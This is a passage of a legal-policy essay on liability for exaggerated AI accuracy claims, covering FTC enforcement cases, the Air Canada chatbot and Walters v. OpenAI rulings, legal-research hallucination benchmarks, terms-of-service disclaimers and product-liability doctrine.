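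### A robot lawyer and a weapons scanner

DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer", at $36 every two months. It promised "ironclad" demand letters and small-claims filings that took account of the law in the customer's situation. According to the FTC's complaint in *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc*, the company never tested whether the service worked like a human lawyer, no lawyers checked the quality of the legal features, and its staff had not tested the accuracy of most of the documents and advice.

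One feature invited victims of assault to sue in small claims court. The chatbot asked for a short phrase describing the incident, gave a stock reply to any further questions or concerns, and then produced a half-page letter demanding money. Another feature supposedly searched a small business's website for hundreds of legal violations when given only an email address. The company's home page attributed a glowing quotation to the *Los Angeles Times*, but it came from a high-school student's opinion piece on a site the newspaper ran for young writers.

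DoNotPay's dealings with the State Bar of California suggest that a regulator's request alone was not enough to make the company drop its "robot lawyer" slogan. In January 2022 the chief executive promised the Bar that the company would stop using the slogan, but it continued. In June 2023 the Bar sent a cease-and-desist notice. The company replied the same day that it had removed the slogan, but it was still on social media and in app stores months later.

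The FTC order of January 2025 required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and to notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. It also forbids the company from claiming, without evidence, that any of its online products performs a professional service as a professional would. "Professional service" includes medicine, accounting and engineering as well as law, so the order would also cover a claim that a DoNotPay product works as well as a doctor. The marketer of the assistant in the opening example makes much the same promise, and would need results from a fair comparison with lawyers and doctors to support it.

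Evolv Technologies sells walk-through scanners to schools, stadiums and hospitals. It advertised that its AI could find weapons while ignoring laptops, keys and other harmless things, and that the scanners would mean shorter queues and lower staff costs than metal detectors. More than 800 schools had the scanners. The FTC alleged that in October 2022 a scanner missed a seven-inch knife, which was then used to stab a student. School officials raised the sensitivity, and false alarms rose to 50 per cent. If that means half of the people scanned, a school of 1,000 students would have to search about 500 every morning.

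Making a scanner like this more sensitive can help it find more weapons, but it also causes more false alarms. Evolv allegedly deceived buyers by advertising the benefits of high and low sensitivity at once. Buyers need to know both error rates at the same setting, just as Workado's customers needed to know how often its detector missed AI text and how often it flagged human writing as AI.

Evolv also told customers that an independent body had validated the scanner. According to the *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024), the complaint alleged that Evolv had helped design the test and had worked with the testers to remove unfavourable findings from the report. An outside test does little to substantiate a claim if the seller can edit the results.

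Evolv settled too, so no judge has examined the evidence in any of these three cases. Requiring evidence for accuracy claims has so far not been partisan. Five commissioners, appointed by presidents of both parties, voted for the Evolv complaint, and an all-Republican commission finished the Workado case.

### Money ordered and money paid

In September 2024 the FTC announced five cases under the name Operation AI Comply. One was against DoNotPay, another was against Rytr, a writing assistant, and the other three were against sellers of online-business schemes that promised income with the help of AI. The number of cases since then depends on the definition. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) counted three on AI-related marketing claims between April 2025 and February 2026, while Fleischaker (2026), in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*, counted more than a dozen "AI washing" cases in 2025 alone.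 The table compares seven of the best-known cases.

| Company and date of outcome | What it claimed or sold | What the FTC alleged | Money and other relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoNotPay, January 2025 | An AI service that works like a human lawyer | No test against lawyers' work | $193,000 |
| Rytr, December 2024 | A tool that writes product reviews | Some users generated hundreds or thousands of reviews | None; order set aside in December 2025 |
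| Evolv, November 2024 | Scanners that find weapons and ignore harmless items | A missed knife; false alarms as high as 50% | None; some schools could cancel |
| Workado, August 2025 | 98% accuracy in detecting AI text | At best 74.5% on non-academic text | None |
| Click Profit, 2025 | Guaranteed passive income from AI | The promises were false | Judgments of $13.6 million and $7.3 million, partly suspended |
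| Growth Cave, 2025–26 | Large incomes, with help from "AI software" | False promises and bogus testimonials | Judgments of $48.6 million, partly suspended; $35,000 from one manager; sale of assets |
| Air AI, 2026 | Profits and refunds for buyers of its AI services | False claims about both, and refunds refused | $18 million judgment, largely suspended; $50,000 payable |

All the large judgments concern promised earnings. The FTC described Click Profit's pitch as "guaranteed passive income using cutting-edge AI technology", according to PPC Land's *FTC settles with e-commerce scheme operators in massive fraud case*. The FTC also says Growth Cave took about $50 million from consumers by falsely promising huge income. The charges against Growth Cave and Air AI also covered what their products could do, but none of the cases that were mainly about accuracy led to a judgment of $1 million or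 more.

In two of these cases, defendants paid or must pay only a small fraction of the judgment. According to the FTC, Air AI's operators must pay $50,000 of an $18 million judgment, or about 28 cents per $100, and Growth Cave's operations manager settled a judgment of $48,597,538 by paying $35,000, or about 7 cents per $100. DoNotPay paid more than both of them together. Growth Cave's two chief executives must also sell assets to compensate customers, according to State AG Report's *FTC Settlement Targets Deceptive Business Opportunity and Credit Repair Scheme*, so that case may return considerably more. Suspended sums can also still come due. In Click Profit, the FTC can demand the full judgments if the defendants lied about their finances.

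Part of the explanation is that people lose more to these schemes. A subscriber to Workado's detector paid $49 a month, while someone buying a supposed business may hand over their savings. The rest is the FTC's legal powers. For years the FTC won refunds under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it ask a federal court for an injunction. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court held unanimously that this section allows orders against present and future violations but no money for past ones. Section 19 does allow refunds, most directly from a company that has broken one of the FTC's trade rules. These include rules on telemarketing and the sale of business opportunities, and the FTC accused Air AI of breaking both. No trade rule covers the accuracy of AI products. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Relief, and Other Relief* in Growth Cave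 rests on a complaint under both sections, while the Evolv complaint used only Section 13(b).

Evolv's settlement shows how little the narrower power allows. Under the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), some schools that had signed contracts between April 2022 and June 2023 could cancel and owe nothing further, but no school got back what it had already paid. The order excluded any school or district that had first run a trial of at least 30 days, bought 15 or more scanners, or added scanners more than 45 days after first using them.

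The commissioners disagreed even about the right to cancel. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, Holyoak (2024) supported the complaint but objected to the right to cancel as a refund remedy that only Section 19 permits. Ferguson thought the clause lawful but "on the very edge" of the agency's authority. Ferguson reasoned that Evolv was still holding schools to contracts it had won by deception, and that an order to stop doing so applied only to future conduct. If releasing a school from future payments was barely within the agency's authority, the agency could not have ordered a refund.

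### Rytr and the case for restraint

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told the FTC to review its past orders and seek to change any that unduly burdened AI innovation. On 22 December, Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025) reported that the agency had set aside its year-old order banning Rytr from offering any service for generating customer reviews.

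The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* makes the case for restraint. A company can be liable for giving others the means to deceive, and the agency listed three situations in which it and the courts had accepted this theory, without ruling out others: the company supplies deceptive marketing material, sells something inherently deceptive, or knows or has reason to know that a customer will use the product to deceive. The agency found no ground for applying the theory in the Rytr complaint, which did not allege that anyone had published a false review. It said that the complaint's reasoning would equally condemn the makers of pencils and word processors, and that treating a tool as illegal because someone might misuse it could stifle a promising technology.

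The lack of evidence is a better argument than the comparison to pencils. Pencil makers don't sell a product designed to produce detailed reviews of things the customer may never have used, and the complaint alleged that some users had generated thousands of reviews. Reopening a settlement that the company had accepted also makes 20-year orders less of a threat, because companies can hope that the next administration will cancel them.

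But the Rytr complaint concerned what customers might do with the tool, not what Rytr had told them about how well it worked. In the order setting the case aside, the FTC cites DoNotPay as an example of the enforcement that it "has done and will continue to do". The agency finished the Workado case a month after the Action Plan appeared. Many of its recent cases also concern claims made to business customers, and Fleischaker notes that the FTC applies the same standards however sophisticated the buyer is. A company that sells research software to law firms therefore can't assume that its customers' expertise will protect it.

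### The proposed statement on accuracy

On 1 July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on AI accuracy, after President Trump ordered it to explain how Section 5 applies when state laws require companies to alter the truthful output of AI models. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026) describes the argument that AI companies have marketed their products as giving the best answer possible within technical and resource limits, so a company that steers its model away from a correct answer without telling users may deceive them.

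The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) applies this even to companies trying to comply with a state law, and names Colorado's AI Act. Under the statement, a company may avoid deception by being truthful about what its model aims to do. The FTC (2026) also argued that federal law overrides a state law like Colorado's where the two conflict.

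The theory has some merit. If a company advertises impartial answers and secretly instructs its model to favour certain products, it misleads users in a way they could hardly discover. But the proposal offers little to the lawyer or the patient in the opening example, because their assistant was wrong due to its technical limits, which the supposed promise does not cover. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) similarly distinguishes this proposal from the earlier cases, which were largely about what companies said their AI could do.

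Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) objected that the FTC's AI policy proposal identifies no false advertisement and no deceived consumer. It compared the proposal to the FTC's 1978 attempt to limit television advertising of sugary food to children, after which Congress cut back the agency's powers. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argued in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government is not allowed to make itself the arbiter of truth.

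That worry is more justified here than in an ordinary accuracy case. In Workado the test passages came with known answers, so nobody had to decide what was true. Under the proposed statement, the agency would have to decide the correct answer before it could say that a company had steered away from it, which is dangerous on contested political questions. The comment period closed on 31 July, and the statement was still a proposal in early August.

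### States, self-regulation and Italy

In September 2024 the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose AI summarises patients' conditions for hospital staff. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, and the state alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate and may have misled hospitals. The settlement required Pieces to explain what any such figure means and how the company calculated it. It included no fine, and Pieces denied breaking the law.

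Establishing a very low error rate takes a lot of testing. A company that finds no errors in a sample can be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate is below about three divided by the sample size. To support a rate below one in 100,000, Pieces would have had to check roughly 300,000 summaries without finding any severe hallucinations. The result would also depend heavily on what Pieces counted as severe, so the duty to publish the definition is useful.

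California has taken a simpler approach for health care. Since January 2026, its Assembly Bill 489 has barred companies that develop or deploy AI from using titles, letters or phrases that imply that a licensed human professional is providing the care or advice. The ban covers advertising and how the system presents itself to users, and the state's licensing boards can enforce it. The rule is easy to apply because nobody has to measure accuracy. A chatbot that calls itself a doctor breaks it even if the advice is excellent. But the rule doesn't cover bad advice from a system that doesn't present itself as a licensed professional. The clinic's assistant, which told a patient on warfarin that ibuprofen was safe, complies as long as it doesn't imply that it is a nurse.

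The National Advertising Division, an industry self-regulatory programme, has also criticised demonstrations that imply performance the AI cannot consistently deliver, and productivity claims based on users' impressions. Fleischaker points out that the division's decisions lack the force of law but give regulators and claimants' lawyers a public record to cite. The Securities and Exchange Commission pursues exaggerated AI claims as fraud on investors, which does not directly help the people who use the product.

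In June 2025 Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, opened an investigation into DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, for allegedly failing to warn users clearly enough that its chatbot could hallucinate. The authority later closed the case without finding a violation, after DeepSeek promised more prominent warnings. Texas wanted better evidence for a specific number, whereas Italy accepted a general disclaimer, which helps only if users change their behaviour when they see it.

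### Compensation and deterrence

These orders compensate very few people. When the FTC collects money, refunds depend mainly on a reliable list of customers and what each spent, according to the FTC, and any remainder goes to the US Treasury. DoNotPay's $193,000 is about what 900 members would pay in a year. A subscription refund is also a poor measure of the loss for someone who lost a legal claim because of a bad letter. Third parties get nothing. The Workado complaint mentions students wrongly accused of cheating, and Evolv's scanner allegedly missed the knife used to stab a student, but any refunds under consumer-protection law go to those who bought the product.

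The money regulators recover is also a weak deterrent. Suppose an inflated accuracy figure attracts 1,000 extra subscribers at $49 a month for a year, bringing in $588,000. If regulators catch one such seller in ten and recover every dollar, the expected cost of the false claim is $58,800, a tenth of the gain. Full refunds would deter a seller interested only in money if detection were nearly certain, but the FTC usually recovers much less than the full amount, and Workado paid nothing.

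The Evolv case is suggestive but hardly conclusive. In *Schools Stick With Evolv After FTC Action*, Cera and Koppelman reported that schools were keeping the scanners and that one customer hoped to buy more. Hunterbrook, a news outlet with ties to an investment firm, published the piece. Schools may have stayed because they were satisfied, because they had already paid for much of the contract, or because the FTC's order gave them no right to cancel.

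The orders have some force against the companies they name. A second false claim can bring fines, and a company that must keep its test records for years will find it harder to make claims it can't support. Other companies may change their habits because their lawyers read the orders. Fleischaker advises AI companies to document their evidence when they make a claim and to distinguish what a product can do now from what they plan for it. This takes little extra work for a company that already tests its products. A company that doesn't would have to start, and whether it does probably depends on how likely it thinks the FTC is to investigate.

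## When it is reasonable to believe a claim about an AI product

Regulators recover little for buyers, so someone who loses money by believing a claim about what an AI product can do usually has to sue the company that made the claim. Unlike the FTC, a private claimant alleging misrepresentation must prove justified reliance, meaning that they believed the statement, acted on it, and had good enough reason to believe it given who they were and what they knew.

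### Lies, careless statements and sales talk

American courts often take these rules from the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of the law written by a group of judges, lawyers and scholars called the American Law Institute. Under section 537, a person can recover for fraud only if they justifiably relied on the false statement. Section 538 adds that the statement must be material, a requirement similar to the one in the FTC's test.

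Under Section 540, the victim of a lie may rely on a statement of fact even if an investigation would have shown it was false. Someone buying land, for example, need not check the public register before believing a seller who says the land has no mortgage. But a buyer may not rely on a statement that they know is false or that is obviously false. In the Restatement's example, a buyer who has seen that a horse has only one eye cannot complain that the seller called it sound.

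Section 552 covers companies that were careless about the truth rather than dishonest. It applies to information that a business supplies to guide others in their business transactions, and it protects only the limited group the business meant to guide. Section 311 covers careless information that leads to physical harm, so it fits the patient on warfarin better. Under the Restatement, the listener's own carelessness defeats a Section 552 claim, though many states now only reduce the damages. A company that lied has a poor case for blaming the listener for believing it, but when both sides were only careless, there is less reason to make one of them bear the whole loss.

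A user who didn't check the output is therefore better off proving fraud, but fraud is harder to prove. The user doesn't always have to show that the company knew its accuracy figure was false, because under the Restatement it is also fraud to make a claim while knowing that you lack the basis you imply for it. A company that advertises an error rate it knows it never measured runs some risk of liability under that rule.

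The claim must also be one of fact. Courts dismiss vague praise as puffery, sales talk that no sensible buyer takes literally. "The smartest legal assistant" is puffery, while "98 per cent accurate" is a claim of fact because a test could disprove it. Many AI slogans fall in between. Thomson Reuters' *AI legal research comparison for small law firms* promotes CoCounsel Legal as "Fiduciary-Grade AI" with which firms can "cite with confidence". A fiduciary, such as a lawyer, must put someone else's interests first, but no test establishes that software is fiduciary grade. The company could plausibly call the phrase puffery, but a buyer could reply that, under section 539, an opinion may imply that the speaker knows facts that justify it.

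### An airline and its chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver. According to the site's chatbot, customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The chatbot's answer linked to the real policy, which ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt paid full fare both ways, and the airline refused the refund.

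In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation over information its chatbot gave a customer. Air Canada had argued that it was not responsible for that information. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was just part of the company's website. He saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

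The decision makes sense because an airline sets its own fare rules. A customer has no better source on Air Canada's refunds than Air Canada, which gave both the right answer and the wrong one. Moffatt also had good evidence of relying on the answer, having kept a screenshot and applied for the refund the day before the return flight.

Air Canada defended itself poorly, however. It gave the tribunal no information about the nature of the chatbot and cited the terms of its tariff without producing them, so Rivers never decided whether a contract term could have defeated the claim. Blanchard and colleagues cite the case as a sign that disclosure gives organisations only limited protection, but it is weak evidence about disclaimers because the decision mentions no warning that the chatbot might be wrong.

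### A reader who had his doubts

In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation suit brought by Mark Walters, a radio host. Frederick Riehl, a journalist, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT produced a false accusation that Walters had embezzled the group's money. Riehl worked out within about an hour and a half that the accusation was untrue and never published it, according to the ABA Journal.

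*What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) explains that the court rejected the claim for three independent reasons. Walters had not proved that OpenAI was at fault, and he could not recover damages because he had conceded that he suffered no actual loss. The third reason was that the statement did not meet Georgia's test for defamation, quoted in Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025), which requires that someone could reasonably understand a statement as "describing actual facts" about the claimant. Judge Cason held that a reader in Riehl's position could not reasonably have understood it that way.

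Riehl had received plenty of warnings. In a court filing, OpenAI pointed to a notice under the text box, another at login, and terms of use that made users responsible for verifying anything they published. According to the passage of the order quoted by AEI, a think tank, ChatGPT had also told Riehl that it could not open his link to the complaint and had no information about the period in which the suit began. These messages came close to a targeted warning (a notice that marks which outputs are likely to be wrong). Riehl also knew from experience that ChatGPT sometimes made things up.

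The two outcomes are consistent if they depend on what each person knew. Moffatt had no reason to doubt the airline, so he believed it and paid for two flights, while Riehl had several reasons to doubt ChatGPT's output, checked it and lost nothing. The legal questions also differed, since defamation concerns how a reader would understand a statement, and Walters himself never relied on ChatGPT.

*Walters* would be much harder to reconcile with the Air Canada decision if it meant that a general disclaimer alone makes it unreasonable to take any AI output as fact. Air Canada could then have avoided liability by putting a one-line disclaimer under its chat window. Goldman observes in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that defamation suits over AI output have no future if such disclaimers are enough. The passages Goldman quotes support a narrower reading, because the judge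 wrote about "a reasonable user like Riehl", who knew of the problem and had received repeated warnings.

The two decisions differ on how much proof of carelessness is needed. Rivers found Air Canada careless with almost no evidence about how it had built or tested the chatbot. Cason expected Walters to show what a careful publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, but Walters offered no such evidence and did not rebut OpenAI's expert. Goldman notes that a company as large as OpenAI more or less sets the industry standard against which a court will judge it. Someone with a loss as small as Moffatt's could hardly afford an expert to challenge that standard.

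The patient who asked the clinic's assistant about ibuprofen had less reason to believe the answer than Moffatt did, but more than Riehl did. Like Air Canada, the clinic put the assistant on its own website, and patients reasonably expect a clinic to know about medicines. But a pharmacist could have answered the question equally well, and the page carried a notice that AI makes mistakes. The patient's best argument is that nothing in the notice indicated that this answer was dangerous.

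### Legal research tools sold as free of hallucinations

Lawyers have a weaker excuse for believing an AI tool's answers, because their professional rules require them to check. Yet companies that sell legal research software claimed to have largely solved the problem of hallucination, in which AI tools produce false information. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Casetext said its product CoCounsel "does not make up facts", and Thomson Reuters, which later bought Casetext, said it avoided hallucinations by relying on Westlaw's content. All three companies credited retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software searches a database for relevant documents and then has a language model write an answer from them.

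In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested these claims with 202 legal questions, registered in advance so that they could not pick questions after seeing the results. Some came from bar-exam preparation, some concerned points on which courts disagree or the law had changed, and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers entered the questions by hand between March and May 2024 and graded the answers themselves. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it stated something false or cited a source that did not support it.

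Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on more than one question in six, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on a third. All three did better than GPT-4, which had no legal database to search. Lexis+ AI answered 65 per cent of the questions accurately, and Westlaw's tool about 42 per cent. Many of the errors were hard to spot. Several times, Westlaw's tool cited a real case but stated the opposite of what the court had decided.

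Thomson Reuters first objected that the researchers had tested the wrong product, as Artificial Lawyer reported in *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024). The company had refused three requests for access to the right one. Once it gave them access, that product hallucinated about twice as often as the one they had first tested. In a later reply, Thomson Reuters put its tool's accuracy at about 90 per cent on the questions customers ask in practice and suggested that the study had used types of question the company rarely saw. This is a fair point, since the researchers chose hard questions and did not claim to estimate the error rate in ordinary use. But even by the company's figure, the tool is wrong on about one question in ten, which is far from avoiding hallucinations.

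LexisNexis replied that its own data showed a much lower rate. It explained that a "linked" citation in its slogan is one that the user can click to read the source, and that a missing link means the company could not validate the citation. On this reading, the slogan guarantees only that the linked document exists. LexisNexis also used the study in its advertising. Under the heading *Stanford study finds Lexis+ AI provides accurate responses*, the company said on its website that the product did so at more than three times the rate of the Thomson Reuters product.

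A guarantee that a cited case exists leaves out much of the risk. Demir (2026) reports in *Commit or Abstain?* that in 42 per cent of the court matters on a public tracker of AI hallucinations, someone had cited a real authority for something it does not support. Under the Restatement, a literally true statement is fraudulent if the speaker knows that leaving out a qualification makes it misleading. A lawyer could argue that "hallucination-free" is misleading in this way, but LexisNexis could reasonably reply that the word "linked" qualifies the claim.

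### Newer tests

The companies have since replaced the product versions that produced the 2024 results. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) tested newer Westlaw and Lexis+ tools that survey the law of all fifty states. Westlaw had advertised its tool as producing "comprehensive reports". The researchers asked each tool 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance. Westlaw answered 58 per cent correctly and Lexis+ AI 64 per cent, compared with the 50 per cent that answering "yes" every time would have scored. Lexis+ AI found only 29 per cent of the state laws in the answer key.

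The answer key, compiled by government lawyers, was incomplete. The researchers fully corrected for the gaps only when scoring a tool that some of them had developed, and the correction raised its score from 83 to 92 per cent. In a sample of 47 of Westlaw's 596 apparent false alarms, five were correct. If that share held for all 596, Westlaw's score would rise by about four points. With or without such a correction, the commercial tools did badly on this one task, which was narrow and difficult.

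Other products did better on more typical questions. For Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), law firms supplied 200 research questions, and lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who had written them. Three legal AI products and ChatGPT were accurate on 78 to 81 per cent of the questions, and all four beat a group of practising lawyers working without generative AI. Vendors had to agree to take part and could withdraw before publication. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that the market leaders were missing.

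This result could help the marketer in the opening example, who promised an assistant as accurate as an expert. Misrepresentation requires a false statement, and a test like this one might show that the promise was true. But a tool can match experts on average and still get one answer in five wrong, so the lawyer who took the claim as a reason not to check would have misunderstood it.

A buyer also learns little about a product's accuracy from the name of its underlying model. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) examined eight systems that researchers had built from four language models and two search methods. On questions about European data-protection law, 20 per cent of GPT-5's answers contained at least one unsupported claim with one search method, and 36 per cent did with the other. The systems generally hallucinated less on questions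 written from a legal expert's point of view than on those written from a citizen's. A vendor that measured accuracy on lawyers' questions and advertised the figure to lay customers would repeat Workado's mistake.

Demir's experiment shows how this kind of error arises. He gave six language models passages from court opinions and asked which of several listed holdings (what a court decided) each passage was citing. For 1,670 questions, he removed the right answer and offered "none of these" as an option. The models picked a wrong holding 38 to 86 per cent of the time on those questions. He ran them at low reasoning settings and without a legal database, so the figures don't describe any product on sale, but they are a good reason not to trust a citation just because it seems to fit.

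### Suing the vendor after a sanction

Suppose a lawyer buys a research tool because the vendor says it does not make up facts, then files a brief containing a quotation the tool invented and is fined $5,000. The lawyer can probably show that the vendor's statement was factual and false. If the vendor knew of the errors from its own tests, the lawyer may even have a case for fraud, and section 540 would then excuse the lawyer's failure to investigate.

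Justified reliance is harder to establish. The lawyer may well have been justified in believing the claim when choosing a product, but using it to justify filing a brief unread is different. The lawyer had a duty to the court to check, and the Sixth Circuit held in *Farris* that a trusted vendor's name does not remove that duty. From its launch, Thomson Reuters' tool also carried a notice on its homepage that it "can occasionally produce inaccuracies". The vendor would compare the lawyer to the buyer of the one-eyed horse. The comparison is a little unfair, since nobody can spot an invented quotation at a glance, but by 2026 few lawyers can claim never to have heard of the problem.

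Even a lawyer who proves reliance may recover only the price of the subscription and not the fine. The court imposed the fine for the lawyer's own failure to check, and judges are reluctant to let people pass such penalties on to someone else, partly because the penalty would then deter nobody. The cost of extra hours spent correcting the tool's errors would be easier to recover than the fine. In *Farris*, nothing indicates that Howe had seen Casetext's old claim about CoCounsel, and if he had not seen it, he could not show reliance.

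Customers apparently cannot sue under the Lanham Act, the federal law on false advertising, although Magesh and colleagues suggest that they could. In *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2014), the Supreme Court limited such suits to businesses whose sales or reputation suffered from the false advertising, and said that a business misled into buying an inferior product does not qualify. A law firm that bought LexisNexis's product therefore could not sue under the Act over the company's slogan, though a competitor could.

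### What the contract takes back

Terms of service narrow these claims further. OpenAI's consumer terms of December 2024 offer ChatGPT "as is", without any promise about its quality. Under these terms, users must evaluate output for accuracy and must not treat it as a substitute for professional advice. Damages are capped at the greater of $100 or what the user paid in the previous twelve months. Anthropic's consumer terms of 2025 include a similar instruction to confirm outputs independently, and cap damages at the greater of $100 or six months' payments. Someone who pays $20 a month could recover at most $240 from OpenAI and $120 from Anthropic, a small part of even a $5,000 fine.

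OpenAI's terms also require businesses and other organisations that use the service to indemnify it, which means covering its losses if third parties bring claims over that use. If the clinic had accepted such a term and the patient sued OpenAI, the clinic could have to pay for OpenAI's defence. Under their commercial terms, both companies also indemnify customers against certain copyright claims, but not against claims over wrong answers.

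The same companies describe their products more confidently when they are selling them. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, compared using it to talking to an expert with a doctorate in any subject. The company also called it its best model yet for health questions, though it added that ChatGPT does not replace a medical professional. Thomson Reuters invites small firms to cite with confidence, but told users of its earlier tool to combine it with additional research. A careful reader can reconcile each pair of statements, but a buyer who hears the sales pitch and never reads the terms will be more confident in the product than those terms justify.

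### When fine print cannot contradict the headline

An "as is" clause removes the warranties that the law would otherwise imply, but it does not normally cancel a specific promise about the product, known as an express warranty. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every US state has adopted for sales of goods, a disclaimer has no effect if it cannot reasonably be reconciled with an express warranty. Buyers of AI tools may still be unable to use this rule, because courts disagree about whether the Code covers online subscriptions, and a clause stating that the written contract is the whole agreement can keep an advertisement out of the case.

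Such general clauses usually don't block a fraud claim. But New York courts, among others, enforce clauses in which the buyer says it did not rely on a particular statement, mostly between businesses with lawyers. A law firm that signed a contract disclaiming reliance on accuracy figures would have difficulty claiming fraud over those figures there. California law is stricter with sellers and voids contract terms that excuse a party from its own fraud.

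Consumers get more help from state laws on deceptive advertising. In *Williams v. Gerber Products* (2008), a case about a toddler snack whose packaging showed fruits it did not contain, the Ninth Circuit held that shoppers need not read the ingredient list on the side of the box to correct a misleading picture on the front. But in *McGinity v. Procter & Gamble* (2023), the same court used the back label of a shampoo bottle to settle the meaning of "Nature Fusion", an ambiguous phrase on the front. By that reasoning, a company could use its terms to explain what "linked" means, but not to correct a claim that its product "does not make up facts" by admitting that it sometimes does.

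Damage caps protect companies least in cases of bodily injury. For consumer goods, the Code presumes that a limit on damages for personal injury is unconscionable, or too unfair to enforce. In Britain, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 forbids traders to exclude or restrict liability to consumers for death or injury caused by the trader's negligence. A cap also binds only those who agreed to it. The patient had no agreement with the company that sold the assistant to the clinic, so the patient can seek the full cost of the bleeding from that company if a court finds that the company owed patients a duty.

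## The duty to warn and the duty to design more safely

The patient who bled after mixing warfarin and ibuprofen still needs a legal ground for suing the company that sold the clinic its assistant. Misrepresentation is a weak ground if the patient never saw the company's advertising. Product liability is a better one because it protects anyone whom a defective product foreseeably injures. The patient would argue that the company gave too little warning or should have designed the assistant more safely.

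### Two kinds of defect

American courts often start from the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, which the American Law Institute published in 1998. Under section 2(b), a product has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided its foreseeable risks of harm, and the lack of that design makes the product "not reasonably safe". Section 2(c) applies the same test to failure to warn, with reasonable instructions or warnings in place of the alternative design.

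An alternative design for the clinic's assistant might send every question that mentions a blood thinner to a nurse. A better warning might appear beside each answer about medicines and tell patients that the assistant sometimes misses dangerous combinations. An alternative design for the lawyer's tool might look up every citation in a case-law database before displaying it.

Product liability is fully strict only for manufacturing defects, where one item departs from its design, like a cracked bottle. In those cases, the injured person need not prove carelessness. Claims about design and warnings are closer to negligence because they depend on what was foreseeable and reasonable. A claimant could try to describe a hallucination as a manufacturing defect, but every customer gets the same model, and the errors come from how developers build and train it.

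Section 2(b) requires a court to consider the drawbacks of a redesign, including the benefits users would lose. This weakens the common objection that strict liability could discourage AI systems that do far more good than harm, which John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, raises in JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The simulation by Yona and colleagues suggests that a general chatbot redesigned to decline whenever it was unsure would also withhold many correct answers. That loss may be too great to justify the redesign. Users would lose very little if blood-thinner questions were sent to a nurse.

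Some states do not require proof of an alternative design. Connecticut's Supreme Court rejected the requirement in *Potter v. Chicago Pneumatic Tool* (1997), partly because it would force injured people to hire experts even where jurors could recognise the defect themselves. In California, under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a claimant can prove a design defective by showing that the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Alternatively, the claimant can show that the design caused the injury, and the seller must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

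Under California's consumer-expectation test in product law, what a company claims its AI can do is relevant, because advertising expert answers raises the level of safety people expect. But California courts reserve the test for products that ordinary people understand well enough to judge, and chatbots may not qualify.

### Whom the seller has to warn

A seller need not warn about dangers that are obvious or generally known. People already know that knives cut, and too many such warnings make them stop reading. An AI marketer would argue that everyone now knows chatbots make mistakes. That is probably true in general, but the patient received a particular answer that was dangerous, and nothing about it looked wrong. Much will depend on whether a court defines the danger as "AI can be wrong" or as "this assistant misses drug interactions". A claim about design doesn't automatically fail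 because the danger was obvious.

Under a related rule, makers need not warn sophisticated users, whose training should already have taught them about the risk. In *Johnson v. American Standard* (2008), a technician argued that the maker of an air conditioner should have warned him that heating its refrigerant could produce a toxic gas. The California Supreme Court ruled for the maker because trained technicians could be expected to know this, whether or not this technician did.

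By that reasoning, a lawyer today could not complain that the seller failed to mention invented citations, even if the lawyer had never heard of them. But the rule covers only risks that the profession should know about. Magesh and colleagues found that Westlaw's new tool sometimes misstated what real cases had decided, which few lawyers could have known in 2024. Similarly, doctors know medicine, but only testing would reveal that a program misses more fractures in children than in adults, and the seller is usually best placed to run those tests.

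Under the learned intermediary rule, drug makers normally meet their duty to warn by warning the doctor who prescribes the drug, since the doctor knows the patient and can weigh the risks. Section 6(d) of the Restatement applies the rule to prescription drugs and medical devices. It also requires the maker to warn the patient if it has reason to know that health-care providers won't be in a position to reduce the risk, as in some mass vaccination programmes.

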